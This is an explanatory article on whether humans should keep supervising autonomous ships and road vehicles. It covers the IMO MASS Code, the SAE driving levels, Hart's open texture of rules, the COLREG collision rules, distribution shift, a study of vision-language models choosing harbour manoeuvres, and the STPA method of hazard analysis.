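# Human supervision of autonomous ships and road vehicles

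## What does it mean for a person to supervise a ship or vehicle that steers itself?

A self-driving system is the hardware and software that steers, brakes and navigates a ship or road vehicle without continuous human input. Drivers already use such systems on motorways. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for cargo ships that have them. The IMO calls these ships maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS) and the code the MASS Code. Usually a person, called the supervisor, still watches the ship or vehicle and can correct it from the driver's seat, the ship's bridge or a room on land.

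People disagree about whether humans should keep supervising ships and vehicles that steer themselves. Supporters argue that someone must be ready to step in because designers cannot foresee every situation and the machine itself can cause problems. Critics reply that people are bad at monitoring automation. They also point to driverless fleets, which have nobody on board who could drive and report fewer crashes than human drivers.

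### One night passage

A small container ship on an overnight coastal passage might have a master and crew aboard and an autonomous navigation system on the bridge. The MASS Code, set out in the IMO Maritime Safety Committee's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), divides navigation into four tasks: planning the voyage, keeping track of the surroundings, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. Any of these tasks can be autonomous while people do the others, and the split can change between phases of the voyage.

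In port, the system computes a route. The master moves one leg further from a shoal and approves the result. Under the Code, which is not yet mandatory, the system should not be able to use or change a plan without the master's approval. An officer steers the ship out of harbour by hand and engages the system in open water. It tracks nearby vessels by radar and camera, predicts where they will be in several minutes, and alters course a few degrees to avoid a trawler. The officer watches the displays without intervening. During the night, a navigational warning closes part of the route. The system alerts the master and follows the detour the master chooses. Near the destination, several small boats cross erratically ahead while the ship holds its heading. The officer concludes that the system has misclassified them, overrides it and steers clear.

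| Moment | Who or what perceives | Who or what decides | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in port | System, then master | Master | System |
| Leaving harbour | Officer | Officer | Officer |
| Trawler in open water | System, with the officer watching | System | System |
| Closed route | System and master | Master | System |
| Erratic small boats | Officer | Officer | Officer |

The columns roughly follow the Code, in which a "control action" can be acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, or carrying out the decision. The Code calls the human or software that performs or supervises these actions an "agent". Most of the night is like the trawler row, where the officer adds nothing that an observer could see. The case for having an officer there depends on the last row, which covers a few minutes.

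### Supervisory control

Engineers call the officer's work supervisory control, in which the machine does the moment-to-moment control while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to shape the idea, and some of the early work concerned the sea. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how operators remotely control underwater vehicles, including some that do part of the work on their own.

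The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing people. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain that a manager gives general directives, and staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results for the manager. When a computer replaces the staff, the manager becomes a supervisor of automation. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors.

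Sheridan and Hennessy define supervision in a strict sense and a broad one. In the strict sense, one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop through sensors and effectors. This means the computer measures the effect of its last action and corrects for it. For example, it moves the rudder, reads the new heading and moves the rudder again. The computer can therefore act on new information with only "blanket authorization" from the person. In the broad sense, the computer may only condense data for display or expand a command into detailed actions, without ever acting on feedback. A self-driving system meets the strict definition. But Sheridan and Hennessy warn that the two arrangements can look the same to a supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer.

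The supervisor works in a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience. The supervisor alternates quickly between monitoring and small adjustments, goes back to giving instructions after an intervention, and applies lessons to planning only over long intervals. In a short account for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), Sheridan adds a sixth step, diagnosis, between monitoring and intervening. This addition is useful because an officer who sees small boats ahead and an unchanged heading still has to work out whether the system has missed the boats or has correctly computed that the ship will pass behind them.

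### Approving, monitoring, or only setting the task

People use the phrase "a human is in control" for arrangements that have little in common. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

When a person must approve each action, inattention mostly causes delay, because the machine waits for a response. For example, a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes stays in its lane if the driver is looking at a phone. When a person monitors the machine and can intervene, it carries on unless they stop it, so its errors go uncorrected if they aren't paying attention. A person who only sets the task beforehand, such as a passenger who gives a driverless taxi an address, isn't expected to do anything more.

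Of these arrangements, approval gives the supervisor the most control but is also the slowest. When two ships are on converging courses, there may be several minutes for the system to ask and the supervisor to answer. A car at motorway speed covers about 30 metres every second, so a driver cannot approve each movement of the wheel. On the road, approval works only for choices that can wait.

One vessel can combine all three. On the night passage, the master approved the route, the officer monitored the steering, and the customer who booked the cargo only set the task. Only the monitoring officer is a supervisor in the full sense of Sheridan's cycle, since the customer plans and instructs but never watches or intervenes. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes a European Maritime Safety Agency risk-assessment method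 that divides monitoring by people ashore into active and passive, roughly the difference between watching a screen and being on call for an alarm.

### The driving levels, by who must respond to a failure

Automation in road vehicles is usually described on a six-level scale, which the engineering standards body SAE International sets out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale makes more sense as a description of who must respond when the system fails than as a ranking of how advanced the car is, though newcomers often read it as a ranking.

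| Level | SAE's name | What the machine does while engaged | Who must respond when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warnings and momentary help at most | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steering or speed | Driver, at once |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steering and speed | Driver, at once |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | All of the driving, in set conditions | A person on standby, after a request |
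| 4 | High driving automation | All of the driving, in set conditions | The system |
| 5 | Full driving automation | All of the driving, everywhere | The system |

Suppose a camera fails on a motorway. At Level 2 the driver should already have been supervising and "immediately performs" the whole driving task whenever needed, according to SAE's role table as reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. At Level 3 the person is a "fallback-ready user". The system can do all the driving within its limits but may be unable to deal with every failure, so it issues a request to intervene. Under SAE International's (2016) edition of the standard, it can then keep driving for at least several seconds while the person responds. At Levels 4 and 5 the system must handle the failure itself and bring the vehicle to a lower-risk condition, for example by stopping at the roadside.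 These two levels differ only in where the vehicle can drive.

A vehicle's level depends on what the person must do. According to SAE Update (2021), the 2021 revision recognised that some Level 3 systems can handle some failures automatically and that some Level 4 systems alert the people inside. Neither feature changes the level, because neither changes who has the duty. For the same reason, a Level 2 car could drive a hundred thousand kilometres without an error and remain at Level 2. Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* reports that the revision also gave Levels 1 and 2 the joint name "Driver Support Systems". The revision added definitions of remote assistance, in which a distant person advises the vehicle, and remote driving, in which that person steers it.

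A good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system doing the same job may look identical to the average driver, according to guidance from the US road safety regulator quoted in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026). Yet the Level 2 driver has to watch the road continuously, while the Level 3 driver has to be ready for a request to take over.

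Specialists also blur the distinction between monitoring and standing by. *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024) describes Level 3 as automation in control with "driver monitoring required". That wording makes the person on standby responsible for monitoring, whereas SAE's text requires them to respond to a request to intervene.

Frizell and Weir apply the scale to warships and find a different problem. SAE's levels assume one driver and one machine, while a ship has many tasks and several people. One subsystem may work at the equivalent of Level 2 and another at Level 4. If a shipowner automates two jobs and leaves one sailor to watch both, that sailor has a new monitoring duty, and in a complicated system the designers may not notice they have created it. Assigning one level to a whole ship is therefore of limited use.

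### One function and the whole ship

The IMO avoids the problem by applying its terms to functions. Under the MASS Code, equipment is autonomous if its makers have designed and verified it to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. A fully crewed ship with autonomous collision avoidance can therefore be a MASS. Extra automation makes a ship a MASS only if it augments or replaces functions that the crew on board would otherwise perform. Frizell and Weir define autonomy more strictly, so a device that is autonomous under the IMO's definition can easily be merely automated under theirs. They use "automation" for carrying out a defined process as programmed, and "autonomy" only when a machine adapts to changes in its surroundings, draws on earlier experience and performs a complete task.

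The operational design domain is the range of conditions in which a single system or function can operate as intended. It covers external conditions such as geography, wind and waves, and internal events such as component failure. The broader operational envelope describes the capabilities and limits of the whole ship. It includes the operational design domains of all the relevant systems, the area and traffic in which the ship may sail, and the division of tasks between people and machines.

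In fog, an automated function can leave its domain while the ship stays inside its envelope. Suppose a ship's collision-avoidance system relies on cameras and its domain requires two nautical miles of visibility. When visibility drops to one mile, the function has left its domain, so the officer posts a lookout, takes over collision avoidance and slows down. If the ship's envelope provides for this way of working, the ship is still inside it, and the IMO Maritime Safety Committee classes the situation as a "degraded state". If the ship instead has no crew and the link to its remote operations centre also fails, nobody can take over collision avoidance. Unless the approved envelope includes another safe way to continue, the ship has left it and must enter a fallback state, a predefined condition such as holding position at low speed. If the ship cannot do that, contingency plans apply.

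The software's domain was the same on both ships, but their envelopes differed because one ship had an officer who could do the job by hand. A claim that a ship can operate safely within its envelope may therefore include a claim about what people will notice and how quickly they will act.

The person intervenes through an override, which the Code defines as taking over control of functions that are under autonomous or remote operation. The override control should be simple, independent of the system it overrides, and immediate in effect. A person responds to a Level 3 request after the machine has detected its own limit and raised an alarm, whereas an override like the officer's for the small boats happens without an alarm and depends on the person noticing that something is wrong.

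### The argument for keeping a supervisor

With these terms in place, the case for human supervision comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Rule-governed systems fail in some circumstances that their designers did not foresee.
2. Such systems can also originate faults themselves.
3. People can notice and correct both kinds of failure.
4. People do so often enough to outweigh the errors that they add.

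Therefore people should keep supervisory control of self-driving systems in safety-critical transport, meaning transport in which a failure can kill.

Premises 1 and 2 are about machines, and premises 3 and 4 are about people, although premise 4 also depends on how often the machine goes wrong.

Premise 1 concerns situations that the specification did not anticipate. Frizell and Weir's version also covers adaptive systems, which may cope with more variation but can still adapt only within limits, whether or not anyone knows those limits in advance. How much the premise covers depends on what "rule-governed" means, particularly whether it includes systems that learned their behaviour from training data.

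Premise 2 can apply in entirely ordinary surroundings, as when a sensor reports an obstacle that isn't there and the car brakes hard on an empty road. Car engineers already treat such hazards separately from gaps in the design. Neurohr and colleagues describe two international standards. ISO 26262 covers risks from system failures, and ISO 21448 covers risks that arise when nothing has broken but the specification or the performance falls short. These categories match premises 1 and 2 only loosely, since a faulty specification can also lead a machine to create a hazard in ordinary surroundings. The MASS Code calls a related case "systemic failure", which comes from flaws in a system's structure, including unforeseen interactions between its parts.

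Premise 3 combines two abilities that need not go together, noticing problems and correcting them. One can therefore accept half of the premise and reject the other half. Sheridan and Hennessy reported a belief, current in 1984, that for most complex processes human supervisors handled non-routine circumstances far better than any computer-based optimal control. Part of the reason, they wrote, was that engineers could not write down the criteria and equations for those circumstances. This belief is about correcting problems. Frizell and Weir credit people with ingenuity and adaptability, but they call monitoring, which depends on noticing problems, "an extremely poor use of human capability".

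Premise 4 is true when a supervisor prevents more accidents than they cause. Let *h* be the number of accidents the machine would have per million kilometres without supervision, *p* the share of them that the supervisor prevents, and *e* the number that the supervisor causes, for instance by overriding a machine that was right. The supervised vehicle then has *h*(1 − *p*) + *e* accidents per million kilometres, which is less than *h* when *ph* is greater than *e*. With invented figures of *h* = 10, *p* = 0.4 and *e* = 1, supervision cuts the rate from 10 to 7. If engineers improve the machine until *h* = 2 and nothing else changes, the same supervisor raises the rate from 2 to 2.2. Premise 4 can therefore hold for one vehicle and fail for another, or stop holding after a software update, even if the supervisors stay the same.

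Even if supervision prevents more accidents than it causes, the conclusion does not follow, because another safeguard might do better, such as a machine that reliably stops when it reaches its limits. The conclusion rules out a person who only sets the task beforehand, because that person is in no position to notice anything, but it leaves open whether the supervisor has to be on board and how many vehicles one supervisor can watch.

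## Can a rule-governed system cope with what its designers did not foresee?

The first premise of the argument for supervision is that rule-governed systems fail in some circumstances their designers did not foresee. Legal philosophers studied this problem long before anyone automated a ship. A legislature, like a software designer, writes general instructions for cases that will arise later.

### Why general rules run out

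The standard example comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), who imagined in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Inventions and natural events keep adding debatable cases, so no drafter can settle them all in advance. Deduction from the rule does not settle them either, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding them.

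Philosophers call this feature of general terms open texture. Hart later attributed it to two limits on anyone who writes rules: they don't know all the facts that will come up, and they haven't decided what they want in cases they never considered. A park authority that failed to predict electric scooters has probably also never decided whether its rule is meant to protect quiet, clean air or small children. Even if it had predicted the scooters, it would still have to decide which of these matters most.

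Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in a 1958 debate, asked about a Second World War truck set on a pedestal as a memorial. *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999) recounts this example and later variations, such as an ambulance. A truck should fall within the core of "vehicle", yet few people would think the rule forbids the memorial. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Fuller used the truck to insist that a rule's language could never determine an outcome by itself. Hart's view would let a designer automate the core and leave the penumbra to a person. But if Fuller is right, even an easy case depends on the rule's purpose, and a machine that has only the wording cannot detect when a case has stopped being easy.

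Software can use precise definitions instead of vague words, but this can turn doubtful cases into wrong answers. If the rule defines "vehicle" as anything with wheels and a mass above 20 kilograms, every object gets a definite answer, but the rule keeps out the ambulance and the memorial and lets in a light, fast scooter. The example fits the interpretation in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* that Hart was recommending that people apply rules in a way that leaves room for discretion, not claiming that the nature of language forces discretion on judges.

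A machine may carry on as normal when its rules don't adequately cover a case. A judge usually knows when a case is doubtful, but a program with a 20-kilogram threshold classifies an ambulance as readily as a family car, and its output doesn't show that the ambulance is the doubtful case.

### Rule 2 of the collision regulations

Sailors work under rules that explicitly allow for situations the drafters did not foresee. The international collision regulations, known as COLREG, contain 41 rules in six parts, according to the IMO's *COLREG*. The full text, in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, is much more precise in some places than in others. A ship is overtaking another if she comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the line that points straight out from the other ship's side. If her crew have any doubt, they must assume she is overtaking.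 A programmer could code both provisions almost word for word.

"Safe speed" is harder for a rule-governed system because Rule 6 lists factors to consider, including visibility, traffic, stopping distance, background lights and the state of the sea, but gives no weights for them. If circumstances allow, Rule 8 requires action "in ample time" and with regard to good seamanship.

Rule 2 applies to all the others, and under it a crew can be at fault for sticking to a rule. Under its first part, following the rules does not excuse neglecting a precaution that the "ordinary practice of seamen" or the special circumstances of the case may require. Under its second part, anyone interpreting the rules must consider all dangers and special circumstances, which may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

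The idea is older than the present regulations. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Good Seamanship* (1937) described special circumstances and good seamanship as two modifications of the general rules then in force. Mariners owed good seamanship whether or not a specific rule applied, and the duty could extend to the conduct that had led to the danger.

Rule 2 is hard to specify for software because it refers to what skilled sailors do, and nobody has written all of that down. A designer cannot leave it out and implement only the other 40 rules.

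### An encounter of three ships

The rules for head-on and crossing ships describe two vessels at a time. Suppose ship A is heading north. Ship B is three nautical miles ahead and three to the right, heading west. Ship C is three nautical miles ahead and three to the left, heading east. All are ordinary engine-driven ships making 12 knots in clear weather, and all will reach the same point in 15 minutes if none changes course or speed.

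| Pair | Situation | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Crossing, with B on A's starboard (right) side | A keeps out of the way; B keeps her course and speed |
| A and C | Crossing, with A on C's starboard side | C keeps out of the way; A keeps her course and speed |
| B and C | Head-on | Both turn to starboard |

Ship A must give way to B but hold her course for C, and ship B must hold her course for A but turn for C. Only C has consistent duties, because one turn to starboard satisfies both.

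All three ships can avoid danger by turning 45 degrees to starboard straight away. No two of them then come closer than three miles, if the turns are treated as instantaneous. But A and B would each break a duty to keep course and speed. Rule 17 releases a ship from that duty once it is apparent that the other ship is not taking appropriate action, but here the other ship may be acting appropriately. Rule 2 allows a departure that is necessary to avoid immediate danger, so someone has to judge whether a danger 15 minutes away is immediate.

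Stopping can make things worse, even when it seems cautious. Suppose C turns 45 degrees to starboard to pass behind A, as she should, and A stops to let B go by. C is now heading straight for A and will reach her in about 21 minutes unless somebody acts again. If A had kept going, C would have passed about 1.6 miles from her.

A program can still choose a manoeuvre when its rules conflict like this. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method, scenario-based model predictive control. At each step the program simulates a fixed set of course and speed changes. It gives each one a score that combines collision risk, penalties for breaking COLREG and the effort of the manoeuvre, and it chooses the one with the lowest score.

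In an example with invented figures, ship A's program gives each action a penalty of 100 times the chance of a collision, plus 10 for each broken duty, plus a few points for effort. Holding course might score 90 + 10 + 0 = 100, stopping 30 + 10 + 5 = 45, and turning to starboard 2 + 10 + 3 = 15. The program chooses the lowest penalty, so it turns. Designers can expect three ships to meet off a busy coast, and these designers foresaw that duties would conflict and set a penalty for breaking one. Conflict between written rules is therefore weak evidence for the first premise.

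A better example in support of the premise is a signal that the planner's cost function does not include. Christensen and colleagues call these planners "geometry- and rule-centric" because they work from positions, speeds and encoded rules. When a moored boat raises the flag that means "divers below", its position and speed stay the same, but there may now be people underwater nearby, and a path that was safe a minute ago could kill one of them. Designers can add rules for that flag and for other such signals, but only for the ones they think of.

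### What changes when the system has learned its behaviour

Programmers write out the conditions and responses in a hand-written controller, whereas engineers produce a learned controller by tuning a model with a very large number of adjustable values until its outputs match good behaviour on many examples. Nobody writes a list of cases for a learned controller, so it makes little sense to ask whether one is missing.

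The first premise therefore needs restating for a learned system: *the system fails more often on inputs unlike its training data, and its makers cannot list all of those inputs beforehand.* This claim is weaker than "a machine governed by rules cannot adapt". It is about rates of failure, so evidence can count against it, and it may be nearly true of one system and badly wrong about another.

Many systems mix the two approaches. A learned detector labels the objects in a camera image, and a hand-written planner applies rules to the labels. If the detector labels a swimmer as a buoy, the planner can follow its rule for buoys correctly and still run the swimmer down. Christensen and colleagues report that widely used maritime detectors recognize only a narrow set of categories and are unreliable on images unlike their training data, which often lacks flags and fires.

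Distribution shift is the engineering term for a mismatch between the scenes a model was trained on and the scenes it encounters in use. A model's average error *E* is the sum over all kinds of scene *s* of *p*(*s*) × *e*(*s*), where *p*(*s*) is how often the scene occurs and *e*(*s*) is how often the model gets it wrong. The distribution is *p*, which changes when a vehicle moves to a new city or a ship to a new port, even if the software stays the same.

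Suppose a model makes errors in 0.1% of ordinary scenes and 20% of unusual ones. If one test scene in 1,000 is unusual, its average error in testing is about 0.12%. If one scene in 100 is unusual in the new city, the average rises to about 0.3%, two and a half times as high. The test would provide little evidence of this weakness, because only ten of 10,000 test scenes would be unusual and the model would fail on about two of them. Kinds of scenes missing from the test would not affect the measured error, however badly the model would handle them.

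A flooded road shows why gaps in the rules are hard to patch. Shallow water may look much like wet asphalt, and a camera can't measure how deep it is. A rule to stop for deep water helps only if the system can first recognise deep water.

Distribution shift also makes it harder to define an operational design domain. A designer can write "visibility of at least two nautical miles", but Christensen and colleagues point out that what a learned model can handle is implicit in its training data, so nobody can read its limits off a specification. Engineers have responded with out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs that look unfamiliar. Some detect poorly performing components, such as a camera in heavy rain, while others detect scenes whose meaning is unusual even though the equipment is working.

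### How often will something new turn up?

Operators often keep logs of odd events, and a simple statistical method can estimate how much the log is missing. It is called the Good-Turing estimate, after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing. The probability that the next event will be of a kind not yet in the log is roughly

*P*(new kind) ≈ *n*₁ / *N*

where *N* is the number of events logged and *n*₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 odd events, and 400 kinds of event appear only once. The estimate is 400 / 10,000, or 4%.

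This works because we can treat an event picked at random from the log as if it hadn't happened yet. It would have been a surprise only if no other event in the log is of the same kind, which is true of 400 of the 10,000 events. Estimating each kind's probability from its share of the log would instead give a probability of zero to anything the fleet has not yet met.

The 4% is a share of odd events, not of journeys. If a vehicle meets one odd event every 1,000 kilometres, it meets a new kind about every 25,000 kilometres. A fleet that covers a million kilometres a day would at first meet about 40 new kinds a day. Most of these might be harmless. The rate should fall as the log grows, but slowly if there are many rare kinds.

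The estimate depends on assumptions that may not hold in transport. It assumes that the next event comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, so it is of little use for predicting a fleet's first week in a city with snow. It also assumes that events are independent, but a power cut like San Francisco's can put many cars in front of dark traffic lights at the same time. The estimate also depends on how the log is sorted. An analyst who files "officer waving" and "construction worker waving" under one heading will find fewer new kinds of event than one who separates them, and Hart's park rule suggests that neither has the one correct list.

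### Unusual scenes on the road

In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Tsipursky (2026) reports the warning in an opinion article, *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, and adds that the regulator later announced it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. Tsipursky's own examples of hard cases are an ambulance that needs a robotaxi to clear a junction, an officer who waves traffic through against the signal, and a construction worker who directs cars around an obstruction.

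The warning is good evidence that driverless vehicles have trouble at emergency scenes. It supports the first premise less clearly, because designers expected emergency vehicles and still had trouble handling particular cases. One fire engine may be parked across two lanes with hoses on the ground, while another is moving slowly with its lights off. The restated premise fits better, since a scene can belong to a familiar category and still look unlike anything in the training data.

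The rule "obey an authorised person over the traffic light" is easy to write but takes a lot of interpretation to apply. When someone directs traffic by hand, the vehicle has to work out whether the person in the bright jacket has any authority, whether the wave means "come" or "go back", and whether it is for this car or the one behind. A human driver settles these questions partly by eye contact. They are classification problems of the kind Hart described, and the vehicle has only a few seconds to resolve them.

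Other mishaps are less informative about how vehicles handle unforeseen situations. Hively (2026), in *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride*, reports that some riders have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes, which can all happen on ordinary streets. So can passing school buses, which Tsipursky lists among the hazards that crash statistics miss. Those statistics also don't count blocked fire engines, so a fleet can block them and still have a low overall crash rate.

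Tsipursky wants regulators to test exceptional situations directly. Manufacturers would identify the conditions in which ordinary driving rules may conflict with emergency directions, show what the vehicle does in each and when its confidence drops, and define what a remote helper may authorise. Such tests would probably catch many of the failures that already annoy fire crews. They cannot include events not yet observed, whose probability Good-Turing estimates, so most of the protection against them would have to come from the vehicle detecting that it cannot handle the situation.

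### A model that was never given the list

The strongest objection to the first premise is that some recent models contain a great deal of information about the world that no ship designer put there. A vision-language model learns from huge collections of images and text, mostly from the internet. It might recognise a diver's flag and infer how the ship should respond, even though nobody wrote a rule about flags for the ship.

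Christensen and colleagues tested this idea with a system that controls a vessel between an alarm and the moment a person takes over. When the alarm sounds, the system takes one image from a forward-facing camera. Ordinary software marks which pixels are water and draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay on the water with a safety margin. It numbers the paths on the image, with zero meaning "hold position". A vision-language model receives the numbered image and a prompt, and returns a short description of the hazard, what it implies, an action and the number of one path. If the model returns no answer or a malformed one, the vessel holds position. Otherwise it follows the chosen path at one knot. The operator can override it with a joystick at any time.

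The model therefore can't choose a path that the ordinary software has rejected. It also can't change the voyage plan. To comply with the draft MASS Code, the researchers left that to the operator.

The researchers used 40 harbour scenes from a small research vessel, ten each for diver's flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. The flags and people were real. The researchers added the fires and signs to real photographs with an image generator, since setting real fires in a harbour was impractical. They scored each model's description from 0 to 1, giving half the weight to recognising the hazard and a quarter each to its implications and a sensible action.

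| Model and setting | Mean delay | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.5 seconds | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.7 seconds | 0.83 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.1 seconds | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.6 seconds | 0.77 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 30.0 seconds | 0.87 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.2 seconds | 0.87 |

The best descriptions were good, and the faster GPT models did almost as well as the slower ones. The differences among the GPT results are smaller than the margins of error. There is some reason for caution because another GPT-5 model did the marking. It compared each answer with a human-written one and wasn't told which company's model had produced the answer it was marking, but it may still give higher marks to answers worded like its own.

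Choosing a path was harder for the models than describing the scene. At least 11 people looked at each image and marked the paths they found acceptable and the one they thought best. The best-performing model was GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, using the majority of three answers. It chose a path that the raters accepted in 68% of scenes, and one of their top choices in 48%. On the same two measures, always holding position scored 45% and 38%, and always taking the path furthest to starboard scored 50% and 13%. The model's lead over holding position on top choices was about four scenes out of 40, and the margins of error overlap.

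In simulations of the fire scenes, the model's choices had moved the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after 60 seconds, while keeping course had brought it 4.3 metres closer. There were only ten scenes, and results ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away.

The models failed most on small, faint hazards. Christensen and colleagues found that about 64% of the answers about diver's flags were in the lowest-scoring quarter of all answers, compared with 1.4% of those about fires. Some of these low-scoring answers still recommended slowing down and keeping clear, which is reasonable advice in almost any harbour. A supervisor who read only the advice might think that the model had detected the divers.

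Whether the delay matters depends on the vehicle's speed. The best path-chooser typically took 16 seconds, in which a vessel travels about 8 metres at one knot and about 100 metres at 12 knots. A car at motorway speed would travel about 170 metres in the 5.7 seconds that GPT-4.1 needed. The method suits a slow vessel with room to wait, but a car would need something much faster.

The researchers also ran the whole sequence five times on the water with a diver's flag. After a delay of about 30 seconds with the model they had picked, the vessel carried out the chosen manoeuvre and the operators took over. But a person triggered the alarm by hand each time. In normal use, a separate fast monitor would have to detect an anomaly before anyone consulted the vision-language model, so the model could not help if the monitor missed the flag. Christensen and colleagues have only small-scale evidence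 that such a monitor works at sea.

The study has other limits. It used one camera in one sheltered harbour, did not cover night or heavy rain, and tested only a single decision with no second look. The researchers call the work a proof of concept. The models date from 2025, so later ones may well score higher.

Even so, failures on unfamiliar hazards look less inevitable than the first premise suggests. The better models handled most of the obvious hazards sensibly, although nobody had trained them on this harbour or given the vessel a rule about fire. The study cannot establish how they would handle a hazard that is also rare in the internet's pictures and text. The models already had difficulty with a diver's flag, which is an official international signal with published explanations. Broad training probably makes fewer things unfamiliar, but the restated premise still holds.

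### People in novel situations

People also fail in novel situations, which is often overlooked when the first premise is used to argue for human supervision. Frizell and Weir point out that automation tends to hand over control when a situation is already highly complex. The earlier assumptions may no longer hold, there may be no defined correct response, and the operator may not have been following events. An operator who rarely does the task by hand will also be out of practice. Frizell and Weir offer no experiment, but they identify a real weakness in the case for supervision, because the events that automation cannot handle are unlikely to be easy for the operator.

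The bridge study contains a hint of the same thing. Its raters did not always agree on the best path, so the researchers allowed up to three "best" answers per scene and wrote that no single correct action existed. They used the raters' combined judgement as the standard but did not measure how often one person under time pressure would meet it, so a score of 68% may be better or worse than a typical officer's.

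Hart's argument doesn't fill this gap, because he showed that someone must decide the unclear cases but not that people decide them well. A supporter of supervision might still want a person there because a person can take responsibility, but that reason would hold even if the machine made better choices.

A supervisor's value for safety depends largely on whether people and machines fail in the same scenes. Suppose a machine mishandles 20% of novel scenes and a supervisor mishandles 30%. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in only 6% of scenes, so the supervisor could be valuable despite being less reliable. If the supervisor also fails in every scene the machine mishandles, both fail in 20%, and the supervisor adds nothing. The 6% is also a best case, because it assumes that the correct decision prevails whenever only one of them is right. This kind of backup is poorly suited to spotting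 a small flag on a distant buoy, particularly if the supervisor is ashore and looking at the same camera image as the machine.

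## Can the automation itself cause an accident?

The second premise of the argument for supervision is that a self-driving system can cause an accident by itself, even in situations its designers expected. In the autumn of 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Waymo had designed its software to deal with stopped school buses, which are common on American roads, but a change to the software made the cars move off.

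### Broken parts and bad designs

A ship's steering can fail because a hydraulic pump seizes, or because a program sends the wrong command even though every pump, sensor and computer is working.

Engineers call the pump's failure random. Nobody can predict when one pump will wear out, but records of similar pumps give a failure rate. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in design, manufacture or procedure, and it will recur under the same conditions until somebody corrects the mistake. These terms come from IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronics to which the MASS Code refers designers. The standard also distinguishes between a fault, an abnormal condition that may stop a unit from doing its job, and a failure, the event in which the unit stops doing it. A wrong line of code is a fault that can stay in a ship's software for years before the conditions that trigger a failure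 first occur.

Under the Code, a systemic failure results from a system's structure, and it can occur even when each part meets its own specification. For example, a power-management program might shut down a generator in calm water just as the collision-avoidance program begins a hard turn that needs both generators.

The IMO Maritime Safety Committee wants risk assessments to cover random, systematic and systemic hazards, as well as foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. The distinction matters because a spare unit protects mainly against random failures. Suppose a ship has two steering computers and each fails on one voyage in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both computers fail on one voyage in a million. But if they run the same faulty program, they fail together. Engineers often allow for this with a factor β, the share of failures that hit both units:

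*P*(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the result is about 0.00005, or one voyage in 20,000. Even this small share of common failures makes the pair about 50 times more likely to fail than if the two failed independently. A human supervisor doesn't run the program, which is a good technical reason to count a person as a separate safeguard.

### Unsafe commands from working parts

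Many older methods of hazard analysis examine what happens if each part of a system breaks. They suit pumps better than software, which does not wear out. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines commands instead. The MASS Code lists the STPA handbook among its references on risk assessment.

Leveson treats an accident as a loss of control, in which a person or a program gives a command that is unsafe at that moment or omits one that is needed. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. Next they ask when each command would be unsafe, and finally how the controller could come to give it.

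Suppose a collision-avoidance function can command a turn to starboard. The loss is a collision, and the hazardous condition is coming within half a nautical mile of another ship. The function receives radar tracks and sends commands to the autopilot, and an officer can override it.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The function does not give it | The ship holds her course towards a vessel crossing from starboard |
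| The function gives it | The ship turns into a vessel that is overtaking on her starboard side |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The ship turns when the other vessel is already too close to clear |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The ship returns to her route before the other vessel is past |

The case in the last row could happen with the radar, tracking program, planning program and autopilot all working as designed. The ship turns to starboard to avoid a ferry. A rain squall hides the ferry from the radar, and after 30 seconds the tracking program deletes the ferry's track, as its specification requires. The planning program now has no ships on its list, so it steers the ship back towards its original route and the ferry.

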